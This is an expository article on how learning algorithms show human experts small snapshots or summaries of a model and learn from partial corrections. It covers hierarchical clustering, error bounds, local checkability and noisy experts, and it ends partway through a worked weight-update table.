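# Compact representations of learned models for human inspection and expert feedback

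## Showing an expert a small part of a large model

A compact representation of a learned model is any stand-in for the full model that is short enough for a person to read. It may be the model's output on a handful of inputs, a few well-chosen examples, a short list of rules or a paragraph of plain description. People need such stand-ins because many models are too large to take in or are written in a form people can't interpret. A hierarchy that sorts several thousand species into nested groups has thousands of branching points, more than any biologist can hold in mind. A neural network consists of numerical weights, and reading every weight would not tell someone what the network does with a given photograph. Dasgupta identifies both obstacles, size and "incomprehensible parametrization", in the 2017 talk *Towards a theory of interactive learning*.

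The *learner* is the program that fits a model to data and revises it after feedback. The learner's *hypothesis* is its current model. The *expert* is the person who inspects what the learner displays and accepts or corrects it.

The learner needs an expert because the data rarely determine which model is right. *Interactive Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering* (Vikram and Dasgupta, 2016) gives the example of a collection of rocks, which one person would sort by value, another by shininess and a third by geology. All three groupings are legitimate, and no algorithm given only the measurements can tell which one its user wants. The expert's corrections supply this missing information, but they cannot replace the data. Determining a tree over *n* items from answers about three items at a time takes on the order of *n* log *n* answers, even with well-chosen questions, because there are so many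 possible trees and each answer carries less than two bits. For 5,000 species that is roughly 60,000 answers, so the learner must infer most of the tree from the data, with the expert guiding it.

### The inspection loop

Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, describe the steering as a loop:

1. The learner selects a hypothesis that agrees with all the feedback it has received so far.
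2. It draws a small set of items at random.
3. It displays those items to the expert, together with the hypothesis's output on them.
4. The expert accepts the display if everything in it is correct, and otherwise fixes one wrong piece.
5. The learner records the answer, refits, and starts again.

The display in step 3 is a *snapshot*, the model's exact output on a few items. The feedback in step 4 is a *partial correction*, because an expert who finds five mistakes has to fix only one. An *atomic question* is the smallest piece of a snapshot that can be right or wrong by itself. In a flat clustering, which divides items into groups without subgroups, each atomic question is whether two given items share a cluster, so a snapshot of ten items contains 45 atomic questions. Dasgupta and Luby also describe an example that doesn't involve clustering. The learner shows a person several video frames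 from a driver's point of view, each with a proposed driving action. The person either approves the whole sequence or corrects the action for one frame, without needing to look at the internals of the program that proposed the actions.

When an expert accepts a snapshot, they confirm every atomic question in it at once. But a learner can rely on this loop only if snapshots are enough to expose any error. Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, call this condition *local checkability*, meaning that a model is right exactly when all its snapshots are right. Clusterings meet it with snapshots of two items, and hierarchies with snapshots of three.

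### Labels, whole hypotheses and snapshots

The case for snapshots depends on the weaknesses of older forms of feedback. The simplest request a learner can make is for the label of a single item. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls this a membership query and illustrates it with poker, where the concept to learn is "the first hand beats the second". The learner might present a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the expert would answer no. Anyone who knows poker can do this, but each answer covers only one item, and the expert never sees the learner's current model of the game.

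In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits its entire hypothesis. It might propose that the first hand wins whenever that hand contains two or three cards of equal value. This is false, so the expert says no and returns a counterexample, meaning two hands for which the hypothesis is wrong, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks.

Counterexamples can be very informative. Angluin describes a learner that keeps a list of every candidate hypothesis not yet ruled out and proposes their majority vote. Any counterexample proves at least half of the candidates wrong about that item, so the learner removes them. Twenty queries are enough to find the right hypothesis among a million candidates.

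The catch is what each of those queries demands of the person answering. An expert who says yes has to know that the hypothesis is right everywhere. Angluin already doubted that a human specialist could do this reliably, and proposed a substitute: the learner draws random items with their correct labels and compares its hypothesis with them. A mismatch serves as the counterexample. If there is no mismatch, the learner proceeds as if the expert had said yes. For the *i*-th such test it draws

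$$q_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\,\ln 2\right)$$

items, rounded up, where ε is the error rate it is willing to tolerate and δ the risk it will run of ending up with something worse. A hypothesis with error ε or more survives the test with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{q_i}$, which is no more than $\delta/2^i$, and these risks add up to at most δ over any number of tests. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first test takes 74 labelled items and each later one about 14 more. Certainty is gone, but nobody has to read the whole hypothesis.

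Later work on equivalence queries has mostly kept the assumption that the teacher can find the hypothesis's mistakes wherever they are. Bhatia (2018), in *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples*, studies one such teacher, who picks the counterexample at random from among the mistakes, which makes learning easier than if an adversary picked it.

Dasgupta and Luby raise a practical objection: the whole hypothesis may be a clustering of a million points or a neural network, which an expert cannot sensibly judge. Their snapshot uses random samples, as Angluin's substitute does, but shows the expert the learner's guesses to review. Angluin's substitute requires someone to label the samples without seeing those guesses.

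Some interfaces let the user browse the whole model. ReVision, the system in *Interactive Steering of Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), displays a hierarchy of documents that the user opens node by node, with a word cloud and a document list for each node. The user can drag one node onto another to merge them, or have the program rebuild a subtree. This suits someone who already suspects where the errors are. However, branches the user never opens go unchecked, and the opened branches are a poor guide to the error rate in the rest because they are not a random sample.

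### Six animals

Dasgupta and Luby use a taxonomy as their example. The learner has a hierarchy over a large set of species and draws six at random: dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra. It then displays the hierarchy restricted to these six, leaving out every other species but keeping the branching among the six.

Suppose, for illustration, that the learner has grouped animals largely by size, and the subtree looks like this:

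((whale, elephant), (dolphin, zebra)), (mouse, rabbit)

Whale and elephant form one pair, and dolphin and zebra form another. The two pairs join in a cluster of large animals, and mouse and rabbit are outside it.

The smallest questions here are about three species, because questions about two make little sense in a hierarchy. Vikram and Dasgupta give the example of asking whether elephant and tiger belong together. The two animals do at a coarse level but not at a finer one, so the question has no answer. An expert can answer whether elephant and tiger share a cluster that excludes the snake. For any three species there are four possible answers: one of the three pairs is closer to each other than to the third species, or no pair is grouped apart from the third. Six species contain 20 such triples.

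Suppose the biologist would pair dolphin with whale and elephant with zebra, and leave the rest of the subtree unchanged. Then the 16 triples that include the mouse or the rabbit are right, and the four drawn only from dolphin, elephant, whale and zebra are wrong. The biologist needs to give only one correction in this round, without listing all four errors or redrawing the tree. In Dasgupta and Luby's example, the correction is ({dolphin, whale}, zebra), which means the hierarchy must have a cluster that contains dolphin and whale but not zebra.

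This rules out the displayed subtree and every full hierarchy that contains it, but it does not specify where the elephant belongs. The learner could comply by grouping the elephant with the dolphin and the whale, which would still be wrong, and only a later snapshot would reveal the error.

Corrections can also imply answers to questions the expert has not yet been asked. Suppose the expert later adds that whale and zebra share a cluster without the mouse. Two clusters in a hierarchy are either nested or disjoint. The dolphin-and-whale cluster and the whale-and-zebra cluster both contain the whale, so one lies inside the other. The dolphin-and-whale cluster excludes the zebra, so it must be the inner one. The dolphin is therefore in a cluster with the zebra and without the mouse. Vikram and Dasgupta count this as a drawback of asking about three random items at a time, because earlier answers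 will already imply the answers to some of those questions, and it is hard to work out in advance which.

### Exact fragments and approximate wholes

A snapshot of six species shows exactly how the hierarchy arranges those six, so a mistake in the snapshot is a mistake in the model. Its weakness is coverage. A hierarchy over 1,000 species contains 166,167,000 triples, and an expert who reviews a snapshot of six species checks only 20 of them.

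A *summary*, by contrast, briefly describes the whole model through selected examples, rules or words, and may be only approximately true. For example, a bank that uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans might fit a small decision tree to it, with five yes-or-no questions about the applicant. An expert can read the tree in a minute, and it gives an answer for every possible applicant, though some of its answers will differ from the network's.

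*Fidelity* measures how often they do not. It is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the summary's prediction agrees with the prediction of the model it summarizes. For a model *f*, a summary *s* and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : s(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\}.$$

This formula compares the tree's decisions with the network's, not with the correct ones. If the network decides 100 of 1,000 past applications wrongly and the tree agrees with it on 950, the tree's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Agreement is the right thing to measure for inspection, because a summary that corrected the model's errors would hide what the expert is looking for. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. All 50 disagreements might be on self-employed applicants, and on a test set of only those people the same tree could score far lower,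 possibly zero.

An expert who objects to a snapshot has found a fault in the model, but an objection to a rule in a summary may mean either that the model is wrong or that the summary misdescribes a correct model.

### Why show more than the minimum

Local checkability requires only two items for a clustering and three for a hierarchy, but the proposals use six or ten for reasons related to the expert viewing them.

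One advantage of showing the expert a larger subtree is context. Three species alone give little indication of how fine the distinctions should be, and Dasgupta and Luby argue that a larger subtree guides the expert on the level of detail. Dasgupta and Tosh make the same point for flat clusterings. Someone who sees zebra, giraffe and dolphin in one group, and whale and seal in another, can immediately see that the dolphin is in the wrong group.

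A larger display also lets the expert choose which error to correct. A question about a single triple might concern something trivial, whereas in a larger display the expert can correct the worst error and leave the small ones, some of which may disappear once the learner has fixed the big one. Dasgupta and Luby cautiously suggest that this freedom may also make answers more reliable, presumably because people can stick to what they are sure of, and the idea has a question mark on Dasgupta's slides. Dasgupta and Luby prove that the learner still reaches a good hypothesis if the expert picks the least helpful errors to fix, as long as the corrections are true.

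The expert accepts a correct display with a single click. If the hypothesis is wrong somewhere, a larger display is more likely to show an error. In the illustration above, a triple picked at random from the six animals had a one in five chance of showing an error, while the full subtree was certain to show one. If 1% of a hierarchy's triples are wrong, between 1% and 20% of six-species snapshots contain at least one error, depending on how concentrated the errors are.

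All of this is plausible, but none of the founding papers tests it on people. Dasgupta and Luby's paper is pure theory and leaves detailed study of the effort each round requires of the expert to future work. Dasgupta and Tosh ran clustering experiments in which a program supplied the corrections. So did Vikram and Dasgupta, who compared several kinds of question on four data sets, including handwritten digits and a small set of animals. Their simulated user had access to the target tree and reported a violated triple, checking the topmost split first. The learner approached the target fastest when this user saw the entire tree, which Vikram and Dasgupta call unrealistic. It was slower with subtrees of ten leaves and slowest with questions about three random items.

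That ranking favours larger displays, but it is based on the number of questions, not the effort of answering them. A ten-leaf subtree contains 120 triples. The program found a wrong triple whenever there was one, without effort, but a biologist at a screen might need several minutes to do the same, or might miss the error and click "accept". Measuring how often people miss such errors would require experiments with human subjects.

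## What can be learned from one correction at a time

In their theory of this loop, Dasgupta and Luby assume that the expert never overlooks an error, never makes a false correction, and has one target model in mind, which is among the hypotheses the learner can choose. They leave open only which error the expert fixes when a snapshot contains several. That choice can speed up or slow down learning by a factor as large as the number of atomic questions in a snapshot, but it cannot prevent learning.

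### Two error rates

Let *c* be the number of atomic questions in a snapshot, for example 20 for six species in a hierarchy. If the expert accepts a snapshot, the learner gains *c* confirmed answers. If the expert instead corrects one answer, the learner gains only the corrected answer, because the other *c* − 1 may be right or wrong.

Supplying the right answer makes learning much easier. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) compare kinds of feedback for learning a hidden solution with several steps. Suppose there are six steps and ten options for each. If the teacher reveals only whether the whole attempt is right, their measure of difficulty is on the order of a million, the number of possible solutions. It falls to about 60 if the teacher points to the first wrong step, and to about six if the teacher also corrects that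 step. Their teacher always responds to the first error, whereas Dasgupta and Luby's expert may fix any error.

There are two ways to score a hypothesis *h* against the target *h*\*. The *snapshot error* is the probability that a random snapshot contains at least one wrong answer. The *atomic error* is the probability that a single atomic question, picked at random from a random snapshot, has a wrong answer:

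$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{q}\,[h(q) \neq h^*(q)], \qquad \mathrm{err}_c(h) = \Pr_{q,\,j}\,[h(q,j) \neq h^*(q,j)].$$

Here *q* is a snapshot that the learner draws at random from a fixed distribution, *h*(*q*) is the output of *h* on it, and *h*(*q*, *j*) is the answer that *h* gives to the snapshot's atomic question *j*. The two rates constrain each other:

$$\mathrm{err}_c(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(h) \;\le\; c\cdot \mathrm{err}_c(h).$$

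The first inequality holds because a wrong answer can only come from a wrong snapshot. The second holds because every wrong snapshot has at least one wrong answer among its *c*. For a given atomic error, the snapshot error is lower when the wrong answers are concentrated in fewer snapshots. The expert notices the snapshot error, since it is the share of rounds that need a correction. The atomic error may matter more to someone who uses the finished model.

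### The expert's choice of error

Textbook guarantees for learning from examples assume that the examples are independent random draws. If a learner receives $(1/\epsilon)\ln(|H|/\delta)$ random atomic questions with their correct answers, where |*H*| is the number of possible hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis that fits those answers has atomic error at most ε. Corrections break this assumption in two ways. The expert corrects only errors, so the current hypothesis influences which questions get answered. When there are several errors, the expert also chooses which one to correct. A biologist who cares mostly about mammals might leave a mistake about insects uncorrected as long as any mistakes about mammals remain.

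Dasgupta and Luby show the effect with a small problem. The items are numbers between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis is a threshold *v*. The learner labels numbers above *v* positive and the rest negative. The true threshold is 0, so the learner is wrong about every number between 0 and *v*, and its atomic error is *v*. The learner starts at *v* = 1 and then sets *v* to the smallest number that feedback has shown to be positive, which is the most pessimistic choice the feedback allows.

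If each snapshot contains four random numbers, all four labels are wrong at *v* = 1. An expert who corrects the smallest number moves the threshold to that number, which is 0.2 on average, so the expected error falls by 0.8. Correcting the largest moves the threshold only to 0.8 on average, so the expected error falls by 0.2. Labeling one random number, with no snapshot to choose from, would have cut the expected error by 0.5. Dasgupta and Luby regard correcting the largest number as a natural habit because it is the most glaring mistake, but here it is the least informative correction.

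For any threshold *v* and snapshot size *c*, the expected reductions are

$$\text{smallest: } v - \frac{1-(1-v)^{c+1}}{c+1}, \qquad \text{largest: } \frac{1-(1-v)^c(1+cv)}{c+1}, \qquad \text{one random label: } \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

With *c* = 4 they give:

| Feedback in one round | Expected cut in error from *v* = 1 | Expected cut in error from *v* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert fixes the smallest wrong number | 0.80 | 0.0181 |
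| Expert fixes the largest wrong number | 0.20 | 0.0163 |
| Label of one random number | 0.50 | 0.0050 |

At a threshold of 0.1, both experts do more than three times as well as the single label. A snapshot of four numbers contains an error 34% of the time, compared with 10% for one number. Of the snapshots with an error, 85% have only one, so the expert rarely has to choose which error to correct. Correcting the largest number is better than a single random label when the threshold is below about 0.6.

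This recovery depends on drawing the four numbers independently. If the learner instead shows the same snapshot every time, with the 20 numbers 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, an expert who always corrects the largest wrong number fixes 1, then 0.95, then 0.90, and takes about ten rounds to halve the error. Labels for random members of the snapshot would halve it in about two rounds.

### A guarantee for every way of choosing

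Dasgupta and Luby's main theorem covers all such experts, including one who tries to be unhelpful. Write $L = \ln(|H|/\delta)$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner holds a hypothesis with snapshot error at most ε at some point within

$$2c\left(\frac{2L}{\epsilon}+1\right)$$

rounds. The bound grows in proportion to *c* and to 1/ε, but only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Half as many rounds are enough for a different promise, again with probability at least 1 − δ: every hypothesis that agrees with the feedback has atomic error below ε.

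The proof must allow for an expert who keeps correcting the same kind of error. Dasgupta and Luby keep a running tally for every atomic question in every possible snapshot. In each round, they divide each snapshot's probability of being drawn among the tallies of its questions. If the current hypothesis is wrong on the snapshot, they divide it according to how likely the expert is to fix each wrong answer. If the hypothesis is right, the expert would confirm all *c* answers, so they can divide it as they like, and they give it to the questions with the lowest tallies. They call the weights added in one round the *effective sampling distribution*.

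1. **Bad hypotheses drop out.** The chance that a round eliminates a hypothesis is at least the weight that the round puts on the questions it gets wrong. Once that weight adds up to *L*, the hypothesis has survived with probability at most $e^{-L} = \delta/|H|$. Summed over all hypotheses, the risk is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never selects a hypothesis whose errors have already collected a weight of *L*.
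2. **Little weight goes to waste.** Give each atomic question a quota of $2L/\epsilon + 1$ times the probability of its snapshot. The quotas add up to $N = c(2L/\epsilon+1)$. Weight on a question that is over its quota counts as wasted. During the first *N* rounds, accepted snapshots waste nothing, because their weight goes to the lowest tallies. Corrections waste at most ε/2 per round, since otherwise the errors of the current hypothesis would already have collected *L*, and the learner would have discarded it. After *N* rounds the unfilled quotas therefore add up to at most ε*N*/2.
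3. **The remaining room runs out.** In the next *N* rounds, a hypothesis with snapshot error above ε attracts corrections with a total weight above ε. At most ε/2 of this is wasted, so each such round fills at least ε/2 of the remaining quotas. There is only room for *N* rounds of this kind, so a good hypothesis must turn up by round 2*N*.

The expert can concentrate on the errors they prefer to correct, but each correction removes the hypotheses that make that error. Eventually the learner's hypothesis makes none of those errors, and the expert has to correct something else.

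An atomic error of ε/*c* ensures a snapshot error of at most ε, and the textbook bound for reaching that atomic error is $cL/\epsilon$ random labelled questions. The theorem's figure, which allows for the expert's freedom, is about four times that. The gap is wider if the goal is an atomic error of ε, because random questions then need only $L/\epsilon$. Dasgupta's slides give the rate for this goal without the factor *c*, but the paper proves that the factor is sometimes unavoidable.

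The proof uses the threshold problem again, with only two snapshots. One contains *c* evenly spaced numbers from the lower half of the range and appears with probability 2ε, and the other covers the upper half in the same way. To reach an atomic error of ε, the learner must lower its threshold to a quarter. If the expert always corrects the largest wrong number, the lower-half snapshot must appear at least *c*/2 times. With *c* = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is ten appearances, which take about 50 rounds on average, while about ten randomly drawn labelled numbers would be enough.

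A second construction gives a lower bound that nearly matches the main theorem. The right answer to every atomic question is 0, but a hypothesis may answer 1 to one of the *c* questions in each of certain snapshots, which together have probability 2ε. The learner always picks a hypothesis with as many 1s as the feedback allows. Each correction rules out only one position, so the learner moves the 1 to another position in the same snapshot and is wrong again, up to *c* times. The expected number of rounds is proportional to $c\ln|H|/(\epsilon\ln c)$, so the main theorem cannot be improved by more than a factor of about ln *c* for learners of this kind.

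### Changing the hypothesis less often

In the basic loop, the learner may need to refit after every correction, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. It also has no way to detect when it has reached a good hypothesis, because the theorem guarantees only that one appears at some point.

Dasgupta and Luby's *stick-with-it* variant deals with both. The learner keeps each hypothesis for *k* rounds, even if corrections contradict it, and then chooses a new one that fits all the feedback. With $k = 2L/\epsilon$, it takes at most $8cL/\epsilon$ rounds, about twice as many as before, and uses at most 4*c* hypotheses. For snapshots of six species that is 80, however many species the tree contains. Since a hypothesis stays fixed for *k* random snapshots, the share of them that the expert corrects is a fair estimate of its snapshot error, and the learner can stop when the share is low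 enough. The second construction above forces at least *c* changes of hypothesis, so 4*c* is within a factor of four of the best possible.

### Ten species and 16,300 rounds

There are 34,459,425 trees on ten species in which every branching splits a group in two. With snapshots of six species, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, *L* is about 20.35 and the theorem's upper bound is about 16,300 rounds. But ten species contain only 120 triples, so a biologist could settle the entire tree by answering 120 questions, or just read it, since a tree with ten leaves fits on a screen.

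Part of the explanation is that a 10% snapshot error is a strict goal for such a small tree. Any one triple appears in 35 of the 210 possible snapshots, or one in six. A tree with even one wrong triple therefore has a snapshot error of at least 17%, so only a tree with every triple right can get below 10%.

The bound is still loose, as a simple count shows. The learner's tree agrees with every earlier answer, so each correction must concern a triple the expert has not answered before, and there can be at most 120 corrections. While the tree is wrong, at least one round in six produces a correction, so on average the learner spends at most 720 rounds with a wrong tree.

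A learner can need even fewer corrections by using Angluin's majority-vote strategy, which also works with snapshots. For each triple, the learner displays the answer that most of the remaining trees give. Every correction then eliminates at least half of those trees, whichever error the expert picks. There can therefore be at most 25 corrections and, on average, at most 150 rounds in which the learner has a wrong answer anywhere. The factor *c* disappears because it came from learners that choose badly among the remaining hypotheses. In the second construction above, a majority vote would answer 0 everywhere and be right from the start. However, the winning answers may not fit together into a tree, so there may be no subtree to show the biologist. Counting votes over every possible tree also becomes impractical as the number of species grows.

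Bhatia avoids the first problem by choosing the actual hypothesis closest to the majority vote. For 34 million hypotheses, this takes at most about 60 counterexamples on average, but the teacher has to pick each one at random from all the model's errors.

The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of species, while *L* grows only slightly faster than the number of species. Beyond about forty species, the theorem gives a smaller figure than the count of triples. For 1,000 species, the theorem's figure is about 5.3 million rounds and the count is about 1.7 billion, both too many for any biologist to complete.

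So the theorem can't help plan how many hours of an expert's time to book. Dasgupta and Luby call it a "crucial sanity check", which is fair. It means that interface designers don't have to teach experts which error to fix, because no way of choosing errors can permanently prevent learning. The theorem is also a reason to be wary of large displays. Going from six species to ten raises *c* from 20 to 120 and the bound sixfold, although part of the increase reflects a stricter goal, since a larger snapshot has more chances to contain an error.

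### What a set of snapshots can settle

The theorem guarantees a low snapshot error. A low snapshot error implies a nearly correct model only if the snapshots together determine whether the model is correct, a condition called local checkability.

Flat clusterings meet the condition with pairs, because two clusterings that agree on every pair of items are identical. Hierarchies meet it with triples. Take the smallest cluster that contains both dolphin and whale. A third species lies outside that cluster exactly when the hierarchy groups dolphin and whale apart from it, so the triples determine which species the cluster contains. The same is true for every other pair, and every cluster with more than one member is the smallest one around some pair, so the triples determine the whole hierarchy.

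Dasgupta and Tosh add two more cases. A system of distances between items can be checked one pair at a time, and a classifier one item at a time. The condition hardly restricts classifiers, since a classifier is right everywhere exactly when it is right on each item. A neural network that labels photographs therefore meets the condition, but only its labels can be checked this way, not how it arrives at them.

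Local checkability fails when the expert's requirement concerns the model as a whole. Suppose an archivist wants at least 20 clusters of documents but doesn't mind which documents belong together. A snapshot of ten documents in three clusters cannot show that this requirement is violated, because the documents left out may be in any number of other clusters. The opposite requirement, at most 20 clusters, can be checked only with snapshots of at least 21 documents, because proving a violation takes 21 documents in different clusters.

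A more serious case is a bank that wants its loan model to make mistakes equally often for two groups of applicants. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of one group and 10% of the other. A snapshot of three random applicants from each group would contain no errors 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% if both rates were 7.5%. An expert can correct wrong decisions in either situation, but no single snapshot violates the bank's requirement. The bank could pool hundreds of snapshots to estimate and compare the two rates, but this statistical audit would give the learner no single answer to correct.

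Some users don't need the whole model to be right. *Diameter-based Interactive Structure Discovery* (Tosh and Hsu, 2019) extends the approach to narrower goals, such as finding the few best items in a collection.

Pairs are enough to check a clustering when the expert would accept only one, but the learner may need larger snapshots when the expert would accept more. Dasgupta's slides allow for several acceptable models and require that a model be acceptable exactly when the expert accepts all its snapshots. Suppose the expert would accept four animals grouped either by habitat, as {dolphin, shark} and {bat, eagle}, or by zoological class, as {dolphin, bat}, {shark} and {eagle}. The learner proposes {dolphin, shark}, {bat} and {eagle}. Each of the six pairs agrees with at least one acceptable clustering, so an expert who sees only pairs will approve them all, even though the proposed clustering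 is unacceptable. The expert would reject a snapshot of dolphin, bat and eagle, because it puts all three in separate groups and neither acceptable clustering does.

### Experts who make mistakes

In Dasgupta and Luby's protocol, the learner keeps only hypotheses that agree with all the feedback, so a single false correction makes it permanently discard the target hypothesis. The usual remedy is to lower the weight of contradicted hypotheses instead of eliminating them.

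Dasgupta and Tosh prove that a learner of this kind still converges on the target if the expert meets two conditions. First, the expert must be more likely to give the right answer to each atomic question than any single wrong answer, by some fixed margin. This condition is weak enough that, with 11 possible answers, an expert who gives the right one 10% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time would meet it. Second, when a snapshot contains an error, there must be at least some fixed chance that the expert responds to a wrong part of it rather than confirming a right one. Otherwise the learner might never get feedback on some errors.

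The first condition allows for occasional mistakes but not for false beliefs. A biologist who thinks that hyenas belong with dogs, when they are closer to cats, will give the same wrong answer every time. The learner will then group hyenas with dogs, and more rounds with the same biologist will only reinforce the error.

When the learner shows its whole model, theorists can calculate how much chance errors in the user's corrections slow learning. In *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) represent all possible models as points in a network and link two models if a user could propose one as a correction of the other. They require every correct proposal to lie on a shortest path from the current model to the target. Some natural kinds of feedback cannot meet this requirement. For example, when the task is to rank items, a suitable network exists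 if users correct the ranking by swapping neighbouring items, but not if they may swap any two items.

Where the condition holds and links run in both directions, about log₂ *M* rounds are enough to find the target among *M* models if the feedback is always correct. If it is correct with probability *p* and otherwise arbitrary, even malicious, the main term becomes

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{1-H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

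For 34 million models, this is 25 rounds with perfect feedback, 47 when 90% of the feedback is correct, 133 at 75% and 862 at 60%. Occasional mistakes add relatively few rounds, but feedback only a little better than a coin toss adds hundreds.

Correcting a learner's mistakes helps less when no available model is perfect. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) study a learner that shows an expert a set of images and asks the expert to point to one of a given kind, such as a house. The learner can find its own mistakes by showing the images it has not labelled "house" and asking for a house among them. If one of the available classifiers is perfect, this takes far fewer requests than learning from random labelled examples. If the best one has error rate η, the general saving shrinks to a factor of about 1/η, or 20 when η is 5%.

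Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, count the expert's lapses instead of assigning them probabilities. Suppose a learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the expert always follows the protocol. If the learner passes *d* mistakes, the expert must have slipped at least once, so the learner throws away what it has learned and starts again. With at most *k* lapses, it makes at most

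$$(k+1)\,d + k$$

mistakes in total. For *d* = 25 and five lapses, that is 155 mistakes where there would otherwise have been 25. The result holds for a wide range of interactive protocols.

Bar Oz and colleagues show that restarting is sometimes close to the best possible strategy. They study a teacher who corrects a label and also names a feature that justifies the correction, such as the lack of stripes that makes an animal a horse and not a zebra. For some problems of this type, every learner can be forced to make at least $(k+1)d - k - 2$ mistakes, or 143 in the same example. When the teacher supplies only labels, the best possible number grows roughly as $k + \sqrt{kd} + d$, so lapses do much less damage. Richer feedback can teach much more per round, but it can also make a learner that relies on it much more vulnerable to the expert's mistakes.

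### Experts who change their minds

An expert's corrections may also each be right but follow different standards. Suppose the teacher with the four animals groups them by habitat one day and puts dolphin with shark, then groups them by zoological class the next day and puts dolphin with bat. A learner that follows both corrections must put shark with bat, which the teacher never wanted.

*A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin, 2022) bounds the number of mistakes a learner makes when it proposes whole models and the target changes over time. With 34 million candidate models, correct feedback and ten target changes in 1,000 rounds, the paper's algorithm makes at most about 356 mistakes on average if the target can change to any model, compared with 25 for a fixed target. About 81 of the 356 come from not knowing when the changes happen. If the expert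 switches between only two targets, the bound drops to about 142 mistakes, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which two. However, this is hard to compute because the algorithm has to keep track of every possible pair of targets, and 34 million models form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

Work from 2026 allows several answers to be correct at once, without assuming that the expert has switched targets. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes the case in which the learner finds out only whether its answer was acceptable. If the set of possible answers is finite and the class of hypotheses is suitably limited, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best hypothesis grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) considers weaker feedback, from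 which the learner can't confirm whether its own answer was correct. Researchers usually test whether a problem is learnable by checking whether a certain measure of its complexity is finite. That test no longer works under this weaker feedback, and learnability depends instead on how fast a new measure grows with the number of rounds.

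## Choosing which parts to show and updating the model

Random snapshots eventually expose every error, but the worst-case bound for a tree of 1,000 species is millions of rounds. A learner can use far fewer if it starts from hypotheses that fit the data and chooses snapshots whose answers it can't predict.

### What the data must settle

Determining a large clustering from corrections alone is impractical. Each answer covers only whether two items belong together, and an item not covered by any answer could be in any cluster. A clustering of a million items therefore requires at least 500,000 answers. To avoid this, Dasgupta and Tosh give the learner a *prior*, which assigns a weight to every hypothesis before any feedback is given. A prior might favour clusterings with a low k-means cost, in which items lie close to the centre of their cluster.

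*Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki, 2026) measures the problem in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, or about half a bit if the expert is wrong 10% of the time. One test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The prior links each image either to itself or to one of its five nearest neighbours, and linked images share a cluster. This leaves up to $6^{70{,}000}$ possibilities, or about 181,000 bits. If the uncertainty were that large, a flawless expert who took ten seconds per question would need about 500 hours.

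Patron and colleagues therefore first run an ordinary clustering algorithm that sorts the images into 50 groups. The learner treats each group as a single item, which leaves at most 129 bits of uncertainty. They score the result on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match with the true digits and 0 is the score expected by chance. The score was 0.56 before any feedback and 0.83 after 100 simulated answers with a 10% error rate. Those answers carried at most 53 bits in total, so nearly all the information about where the 70,000 images belong came from the images themselves. However, feedback cannot fix mistakes inside a group, and these cap the score at 0.84 for MNIST and 0.51 for a data set of glass samples.

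### Structural query-by-committee

Dasgupta and Tosh's algorithm, *structural query-by-committee*, uses the current weights both to choose snapshots and to learn from the answers. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights. This is the hypothesis it will display.
2. It draws a random set of items and two more hypotheses.
3. It computes the share of atomic questions about those items on which the two hypotheses disagree. With a probability equal to that share, it keeps the set. Otherwise it returns to step 2.
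4. It shows the expert the first hypothesis's output on the chosen items, and the expert confirms or corrects at least one atomic question.
5. It multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that contradicts the answer by $e^{-\beta}$, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, if the expert gives answer $y$ to atomic question $a$, the weight $\pi(h)$ of each hypothesis changes to

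$$\pi_{\text{new}}(h) \;\propto\; \pi(h)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\mathbf{1}[h(a)\neq y]\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the hypothesis contradicts the answer and 0 if it agrees.

Query-by-committee, an older algorithm, requests the label of any item on which two randomly drawn classifiers disagree. Applied directly to snapshots, this rule would waste the expert's time, because two good clusterings of ten items will often differ on some minor pair. The learner avoids this by keeping a set with probability equal to the share of pairs on which the two clusterings differ. That probability is about 2% if they differ on one of the 45 pairs and 44% if they differ on 20.

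### One update on three clusterings

Suppose only three clusterings are possible, and a snapshot contains a dolphin, a whale, a shark and a zebra. The expert's target is the grouping by zoological class.

- **Habitat:** {dolphin, whale, shark}, {zebra}
- **Class:** {dolphin, whale, zebra}, {shark}
- **Three groups:** {dolphin, whale}, {shark}, {zebra}

The snapshot has six pairs. The habitat and class clusterings differ on four of them, and each differs from the three-group clustering on two. With starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the learner would keep this set of animals 31% of the time when it came up in step 2.

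Suppose the learner displays the habitat clustering and the expert answers that dolphin and shark belong in different clusters. Only the habitat clustering contradicts this answer, so with β = 1 its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.184. The learner then rescales all three weights. In a later round, the expert mistakenly says that dolphin and zebra belong in different clusters, which contradicts the target.

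| Clustering | Starting weight | After the true correction | After the later slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 50.0% | 26.9% | 37.2% |
| Class (target) | 30.0% | 43.9% | 22.3% |
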